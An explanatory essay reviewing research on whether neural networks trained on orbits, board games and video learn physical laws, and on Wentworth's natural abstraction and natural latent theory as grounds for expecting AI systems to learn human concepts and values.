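In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, totaling 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets, and its star had between half and five times the Sun's mass. The data listed positions at intervals of a week or six months. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an exact ellipse.

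The transformer's predictions of orbits in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² > 0.9999). One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. It relies on the fact that a few examples never determine the answers to new cases, so the answers a learner gives there depend on its inductive bias. The probe has five steps:

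1. Choose a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input. For an orbit, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make many small datasets in which the state alone determines the correct output.
3. *Fine-tune* a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Run every copy on the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state get the same output from each copy, and whether inputs in different states usually get different outputs.

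Both checks in the last step are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same output would pass the first one perfectly.

Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so the researchers compared the transformer with an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the state. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its outputs for two orbits would be close whenever the oracle's were. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states and different outputs for orbits with very similar states.

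The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted forces were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's formula is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

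where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When the researchers applied the same search to an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

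Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network. When predictions are poor, a search for formulas can fit their errors, which vary from sample to sample. The results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but are weaker evidence that it contained five other laws.

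Mass also complicated the test. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions contain almost no information about it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the masses. It did no better, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

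### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds whose states are easy to define. In the *lattice*, a walker on a line of two to five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. In the board game Othello, two players place discs on 64 squares. The researchers tested transformers, LSTMs and three other kinds of network, all of which received only the sequence of moves.

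The move a network rated most likely was legal every time in the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The lattice result is less impressive than it looks, because a network could get a perfect score by predicting "stay put" every time, which is always legal.

The probe gave lower scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five lattice positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures.

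In Othello, the networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.63 for telling boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when they were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, many of the incorrect reconstructions still had the right set of legal moves. This grouping suits networks trained only to predict the next move.

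The networks appear to have learned more about the board than which moves are legal. After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on Othello games could tell which player had more discs, which requires more than a list of legal moves. Its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% for a transformer that started from random parameters.

### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three reasons why the orbit transformer had not learned Newton's mechanics, all to do with how it received and used positions.

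The first was the use of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The tokens' internal representations began as random numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a *linear probe*, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from the probe's output appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this badly cannot accurately calculate the distances it needs to calculate forces.

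In a smaller experiment with sine waves, the quality of the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up when it predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used numbers predicted better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of data.

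These networks still did not represent forces accurately. The remaining cause was the *context length*, the number of earlier positions that the network can use. Newton's mechanics needs only two, because for a short time step Δt,

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_i}{\|\vec r_i\|^3}$$

r_i is the planet's position relative to the star at step i, and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. In this experiment's units, GM is 1 and the time step is 0.2, so gravity shifts a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 by about 0.04 per step.

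A network with a context of 100 can instead fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it. Linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation gave these results:

| | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | Higher | Lower |

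The network with the long context predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ellipses being less sensitive to noise. An error in one of 100 positions hardly changes the fitted ellipse, but an error in one of two positions greatly changes the estimated velocity. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's description, and the researchers obtained Newton's by withholding most of the positions an ellipse could be fitted to. Architecture also mattered in the rule 54 experiment, where only looped networks appeared to learn the short rule.

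Restricting the context to two positions would not have been enough for the original data, in which Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass. A network would need at least three positions to infer that mass. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position.

Parts of the architecture other than context length also affect what a network represents. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied networks that predict the steps of a walker heading for a target on a grid. It found that a transformer's first attention layer extracted the walker's position relative to the target and the time remaining. Recurrent networks predicted the steps equally well without isolating this information in a separate stage.

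### Whether fine-tuning changes what it measures

The inductive bias probe changes the network it examines, since every copy goes through further training. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this training can destroy the knowledge the probe is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted only a linear probe. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

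Researchers found that fine-tuning weakened a network's representations of speed and distance. One likely reason is that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network could fit those examples in ways that failed on other examples.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of a supernova, but the networks predicted them badly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict internal energy during the fine-tuning.

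A failure after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the original network lacked information about forces. But the correlation of 0.91 is not strong evidence that the network learned Newton's mechanics either. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in a network that mainly represented ellipses. Any network that tracks a planet's distance from its star will contain something that correlates with the force. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's estimates found a 1/r² term, but added it to a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

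Vafa and colleagues pointed out that when several kinds of state can be read from a network, a linear probe cannot show which one the network uses. An experimenter could investigate this by changing the network's representation of force and checking whether the predicted position changes as Newton's law requires.

### Physical laws in video models

Video is closer to the street camera's data, because a model has to work out the positions of objects from pixels. For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulation of moving and colliding objects. They tested video models on conditions like those in training, on new combinations of familiar elements, and on conditions outside the training range. They found that when the models generalised, they imitated the closest training example. Colour mattered most in determining which example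 was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not be enough for them to discover fundamental laws.

Commercial-style video generators have had trouble even with falling objects. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that apparent gravity in their videos ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Slow motion would also make gravity look weak, so the researchers compared the relative timing of falls, which slow motion doesn't change. Most models still violated Galileo's principle that objects fall at the same rate.

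Two experiments on newer models from November 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical images that lead to opposite outcomes. In one image, for example, a box sits a few millimetres short of the point where it would fall off a table, and in the other it is just past that point. A model solves a pair only if it generates the right outcome for both images, so random guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

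The best model solved 18.3% of the pairs, averaged over real and simulated scenes, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The scores were below chance because the models usually generated the same outcome for both images in a pair. When the researchers stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7%, so a large part of the difficulty was predicting the outcome rather than drawing it.

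The images contained the information needed to predict the outcome. In one test, a language model that wrote code to measure the images predicted correctly in more than 99% of the simulated scenes. Running its measurements through a physics simulator changed only four of 761 predictions. For these tasks, a human-scale fact, such as how far a box overhangs an edge, was enough.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got much better results from video models that they trained further on a single kind of scene. They used 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded accurate video and contained no term for obeying physical laws. They then tested three effects:

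- *Resonance*: the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency.
- *The arc*: a rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it rises as it swings out.
- *Softening*: large swings take longer than small ones. A swing released from 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one released from 10 degrees.

All six models reproduced resonance, and five reproduced all three effects after seeing two seconds of motion. Softening was the most striking success because it accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Most of the softening remained when the researchers replaced the two seconds of motion with a swing whose period did not depend on its size, so the models were not simply copying the period they had just seen.

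Given a single image, only Wan reproduced softening, in three of four runs. Hunyuan and Helios left a lamp released at 60 degrees hanging motionless, but Hunyuan made it swing correctly when given a moving clip that ended in the same position. A still image does not show velocity, so the models had to start a swing from rest in an unfamiliar position. The other three models generally made the swing too small or gave it the wrong period.

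This helps reconcile the two experiments. Luo and colleagues gave each model one still image of a scene near a tipping point, with no further training. The same version of Wan solved only 14% of their pairs. A model can learn how a system moves and still fail to work out its current state from an image.

A model may also contain relevant information that does not affect its videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran video generators in reverse on real and physically impossible clips, then fitted linear probes to the internal states. The probes distinguished possible from impossible clips with about 81% accuracy in the best model. Probes applied to the compressed video that the model received scored 50%, which is chance. As with orbits, being able to read information from a network does not show that the network uses it.

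Li and colleagues count a law as learned when a model's videos obey it in new cases, whatever the model computes internally. Their results are therefore good evidence about the models' predictions, but they do not show whether the models represent forces, angles or a large collection of typical swings.

### One law for many kinds of data

The orbit experiments show that a network can predict accurately without learning the more general law. But even an ideal learner that favors simplicity might not have done better with the same data. The simulated planets followed exact ellipses, without the irregularities that led astronomers to Neptune, so Kepler's description already covered everything in the data that Newton's law could explain.

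The argument for physics-level models depends on one set of laws covering many kinds of observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program for ellipses takes 2,000 bits and a program for Newton's mechanics takes 2,500. For a network trained only on orbits, the ellipse program is the shorter description of the data. If the data also include falling objects, tides and comets that pass close to Jupiter, and each needs its own 1,000-bit rule in the first program but only 200 bits of set-up in the second, the totals become 5,000 and 3,100 bits, and the Newtonian program is shorter.

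Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would not have a physics-level model in the sense relevant to the argument, because Newtonian gravity is an approximation to general relativity and the basic units in these experiments are whole planets and stars. The models of the lamp are not physics-level in this sense either, because they could describe it with an angle and a length instead of the positions of its atoms.

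Language models are trained on many kinds of data, including textbooks that state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. This shows that a model trained on text about a law can still fail to recognise it in a list of numbers, but the test was small and the models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

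Video models also generally did worse in the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026) on scenes that involved several physical laws than on scenes that involved one. When one process follows another, the position and velocity at the end of the first are the starting point for the second, and the models often failed to carry them over.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Park trained transformers to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data included the cities' code numbers and the answers, but not the cities' coordinates. Networks trained on only one kind of question represented the cities quite differently from one another. Training on two or three kinds made the representations more alike, even between networks that had no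 kind of question in common. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling, their similarity reached about 0.85.

A network could not learn to tell whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but it could when trained on any other task as well. This supports the idea that training on varied data makes a network more likely to learn a shared description, though here that description was a map of cities rather than anything more fundamental.

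The shared map did not always behave like a single compact model. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a network that had learned all seven tasks. When the network learned the cities through questions about angles, it could use them in the other tasks too. When it learned them through questions about distances, it could answer further distance questions about them but could not use them in the other tasks.

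## Whether the learned concepts would be human ones

A learner that lacks the capacity to track particles could still divide up a street in many ways, such as into pedestrians and trees or into patterns that no language has a word for. Image-recognition networks have learned both kinds of concept. Some contain a neuron that responds to trees, but researchers have also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Some image classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely mostly on shape.

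The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is one reason to expect human concepts anyway. An *abstraction* here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail of a thing. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Many kinds of mind that learn or evolve in our world arrive at roughly the same abstractions.
2. These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
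3. They mostly consist of information that matters far away.

### What survives at a distance

When a camera photographs a tree from across the street, the exact positions of the tree's molecules make no usable difference to the image. *Alignment By Default* explains that noise in the air between the tree and the camera wipes out that information but preserves the tree's height and position.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth uses a gas as his example. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If it multiplies the uncertainty by 100, ten collisions multiply it by 10^20, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Any observer who starts with even a tiny uncertainty, whether a person or a superintelligence, soon has only the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume to predict its behavior from.

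Wentworth's *telephone theorem* generalises the example to any world in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Information that still matters arbitrarily far away must pass through every intermediate step almost perfectly. If each step loses 1% of a signal, about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps.

A learner with limited memory does best to keep the summaries that will matter later. The noise determines which summaries those are, so different learners should keep similar ones.

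Wentworth supports the second claim with how babies learn words. A concept of an apple divides the 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images into apples and non-apples. Learning an arbitrary division would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, yet a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but weaker evidence about machines, because babies also share a type of brain.

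### Wentworth's estimates

In 2020, Wentworth gave a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He argued that the concept "tree" summarises the information about one tree that is relevant to distant trees, even though the inside of a tree is biologically messy, and that "human" does the same for people. He treated a person's values as one component of the information in "human", just as a tree's branching pattern is one component of the information in "tree". He was most unsure about how to treat such components, but he also had substantial doubt about whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the problem at all.

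He was much less confident that training could make use of the embedding. He gave a 10–20% chance that, if the embedding existed, further training on human feedback would produce a system that pursued human values. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to point to those values, but too noisy for the system to learn how people produce the feedback instead. Multiplying the estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%.

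Wentworth later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between the things people value and values themselves. He was confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about values, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He also described the 70% as his estimate for the hypothesis together with the claim about things people value, and raised it to at least 85%. The original essay had attached the 70% to an embedding of values, so the higher figure does not mean that he had become more confident about values.

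### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

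$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

H(Λ|X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ to someone who already knows X. Mediation means that, given Λ, neither part carries further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ.

Suppose two cameras film different streets in one town, and the only connection between their images is whether it is raining. Rain is then a natural latent, because either image shows whether it is raining and, given that information, the images are independent.

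The main theorem is that any variable Λ that satisfies mediation determines any variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common has to go through Λ, and they both contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. If mediation holds only to within ε_med bits and redundancy to within ε_red bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

A second learner might track billions of droplets and have no variable for rain. If its variables explain the whole connection between the two cameras, their values still determine whether it is raining.

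Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. One learner tracks whether the first batch came up mostly heads, and the other tracks the exact bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, unless the bias is close to one half, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1,000 flips show the bias to within about 0.03, so only the 6% of biases between 0.47 and 0.53 leave much doubt, and each leaves at most one bit.

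By the theorem, the exact bias determines "mostly heads" to within about 0.12 bits. Specifying the majority with no other information would take a full bit, so the second learner's variable contains most of the information in the first learner's concept. But "mostly heads" does not determine the exact bias, because it does not distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Two concepts determine each other only when both are natural latents, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they still approximately determine each other when they meet the conditions only approximately.

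No weaker condition would guarantee a translation. The second learner could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. A concept recoverable from every permitted model must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

These theorems measure entropy and ignore program length, so they guarantee that some function computes the rain from the droplets, but the program for it could be extremely long. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth notes that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. Its internal state would contain the information about whether it was raining, but nobody without the key could read it. The pointer to a natural latent can therefore still be very long. To expect a short one, we also need the argument from limited capacity.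 A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so limited capacity favors storing something close to it.

### Learners that only partly agree

The theorems assume that both learners make identical predictions, which real learners never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample for learners whose predictions are only approximately the same. In it, 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn one learner's probabilities into the other's, yet a natural latent can be lost in the change. One reader replied that this may be correct behaviour, since a short report of a decisive experiment can change which concepts a scientist should use. Even if so, two learners with nearly the same predictions have no general guarantee of a translation between their concepts.

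Another difficulty is that a small volume of gas gives only an estimate of the temperature, so redundancy fails if one demands the exact value. A *stochastic natural latent* has to meet a looser condition, that each of the three variables X₁, X₂ and Λ mediates between the other two, which is fairly easy to test for in data. The theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is that if such a variable exists, so does one that approximately satisfies the stricter conditions. The first proof, from August 2025, had an invalid step that its authors could not repair, and they published a new proof in August 2026.

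Most concepts also concern only part of a learner's data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* therefore assigns each latent variable to the set of observations it helps to explain. *Condensation and Relevance* compares this to a library's card catalogue. Like Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat aims to show that learners who agree about instrument readings will also share abstract concepts. According to his *Research Directions in Condensation*, how closely the concepts of two good models should match depends on whether the concepts within each model are *well separated*, meaning that they explain sufficiently different sets of observations.

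| Models with well-separated concepts | Expected match |
|---|---|
| Both | One concept to one concept |
| One | One concept to a group of concepts |
| Neither | Each concept follows from a few of the other model's |

Separation can fail, as with the concepts of a tree and one of its branches. If the branch is small, a learner can work out the tree's overall shape without seeing it. If the branch makes up much of the tree, the two concepts overlap, and another learner might divide the tree differently. Eisenstat expects this kind of problem in systems with structure at every scale, such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and he leaves those cases open.

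Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that enough diversity between classes of data determines the hidden concepts behind them, without assumptions about their type. If only some classes are diverse enough, the guarantee covers only some of the concepts. The result fits Park's finding that networks trained on more kinds of question about cities developed more similar representations of those cities.

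### Text that people wrote

Another reason to expect language models to learn human concepts is that people used those concepts to write the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept of a promise takes 100,000 bits to represent and saves a tenth of a bit each of the ten million times it helps predict the text. It then saves a million bits, ten times as many as it takes to represent.

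Nothing in this calculation depends on physics. If people lived in a world that ran on the rules of the Game of Life and wrote the same books, the concept would save the same number of bits. A concept can also save bits without describing anything real, as the concept of a ghost does by helping to predict ghost stories. Someone looking for the values of a person who cares about ghosts would therefore have a better chance of finding that concept in a language model than in a physics-level model.

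The same argument applies less strongly to photographs. People choose what to photograph, and most cameras record the light that human eyes can see. The argument does not apply to a network trained only on simulations of quantum systems.

Concepts that humans don't use can also help to compress text. A network can save bits by tracking patterns in spelling or formatting that no writer noticed. A concept of fairness that predicts what people write about fairness may differ from one that predicts how they act.

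### How far networks agree

If many kinds of learner arrive at the same concepts, separately trained networks should represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and perform better, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as saying that networks approach an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure.

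One way to test this is to show two networks the same 1,000 pictures and find, in each network, the ten pictures represented most similarly to each one. Unrelated networks would have about 1% of these neighbours in common. Another measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of pictures and gives a score from 0 to 1.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA to compare language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models scored 0.864. The trained models were similar mostly in how they processed the input, and they were most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality.

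The untrained models score highly before they have any concepts to share, perhaps because they pass on their input with little change. A high score is therefore not evidence of shared concepts, and the drop after training does not show that the trained models have few concepts in common.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), drawing on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), warns that the apparent alignment may also partly reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations. Researchers can correct for this by comparing alignment scores with those that chance alone would produce.

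Recent findings differ about what remains. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) found that agreement in overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement in nearest neighbours persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after correction, vision and language models still matched in how items related to each other across the whole set, and that the match generally improved with model capacity. Exact distances matched much less. Under both findings, two networks could each represent an oak as closer to a pine than to a bus, but differ in how much closer. That could be enough to find a concept of trees from examples, but not to copy a precise measure of value from one network to another.

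The hypothesis also predicts that better models will represent things more like human brains do. *The Platonic Brain* notes that concepts that appear in similar linguistic contexts tend to produce similar brain activity. A language model could therefore resemble a brain because it had learned the statistics of text. The resemblance would not show that both had discovered the natural divisions of the physical world.

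Most of this evidence comes from models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) fairly summarizes the field as finding that models trained for similar tasks sometimes show some convergence.

### Whether the observer chooses the summary

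One objection to the hypothesis is that physics does not determine a single set of summaries. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for example, physicists divide its possible states into cells whose size they choose. Observers with other instruments or interests might divide the states differently and end up with different concepts.

Wentworth's gas example suggests a reply. Cell size changes the calculated entropy, but no choice of cells restores the detail that collisions have wiped out. This is persuasive for a gas that has reached equilibrium, but less so for an observer who wants to predict the next nanosecond or a sound wave crossing the gas, because some of the detail still matters in those cases.

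The concepts an observer learns also depend on the observer's position. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answers that each signal is a natural abstraction within the region it reaches. Observers in different places would learn different concepts, but each could learn the other's by moving. Similarly, people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would quickly form one if it fell.

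This reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require both learners to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, but do not specify how to divide them.

### Whether concepts become alien again

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that as AI systems become more capable, their concepts get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. In his view, very simple models are easy to follow, but somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. The concepts become clear around human level and alien beyond it.

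A commenter on *The Plan* gives a reason to expect the last stage. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it isn't −96°C. A simulation can produce the number, but the cause involves too many interactions for a person to keep in mind. A system that could keep track of them all might have useful concepts with no human equivalent.

Wentworth expects AI systems to use unfamiliar concepts, but mostly ones that people can learn. Quantum mechanics is a precedent, since nobody had its concepts 200 years ago and students learn them now. A recent proof by the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro is another example. According to one account, all work on the problem since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős had moved from analysis to probability. The proof surprisingly avoided that step, but it used a function that number theorists already knew well.

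Wentworth makes an exception for systems with enough hardware to use abstractions that cannot fit in a human brain. He therefore accepts the prediction of alien concepts for sufficiently powerful systems, and the disagreement is about when it comes true. Even a system with alien concepts would still have a use for the ones people think with if it had to predict what people write or do, unless it could simulate their brains directly.

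### Trees and values

The case for a shared concept is stronger for trees than for values. A learner can discover most of the general facts about trees from any large sample of them, so two separate large samples give nearly the same information, as the redundancy condition requires.

To apply the conditions to values, let X₁ be the choices a woman makes this year and X₂ the choices she makes next year. Her values affect both, but so do her income, her habits and the street she lives on. A variable that left any of these out would fail mediation, so the natural latent includes all of them, and someone would still have to separate her values from the rest. *The Plan* reports that one can sometimes use the conditions to divide a summary into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit, by looking for parts that are natural over different regions. It is not known whether a person's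 values form such a part.

Another commenter on *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love and humour depend on the design of human minds, so an AI with a different design might not find them natural. How people's values would change as they learned more may also depend on the design of human minds.

The best reply uses Wentworth's distinction between values and the things people value. Suppose a model already has about a million concepts, and a person's values are a weighted list of 1,000 of them. Naming each concept takes 20 bits and giving its weight takes perhaps 20 more, so the whole list takes 40,000 bits, compared with the invented figure of 10^7 bits for a definition written from scratch. Someone answering yes-or-no questions at the earlier rate could specify the list in under five days, while the definition from scratch would take more than three years.

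The saving depends on values being such a list. People also change their minds about what is fair after hearing an argument, and a list of weights does not determine which arguments would persuade them. A language model trained on many such arguments may predict their effects well, but whatever it uses to make those predictions could be much harder to locate than its concept of a tree.
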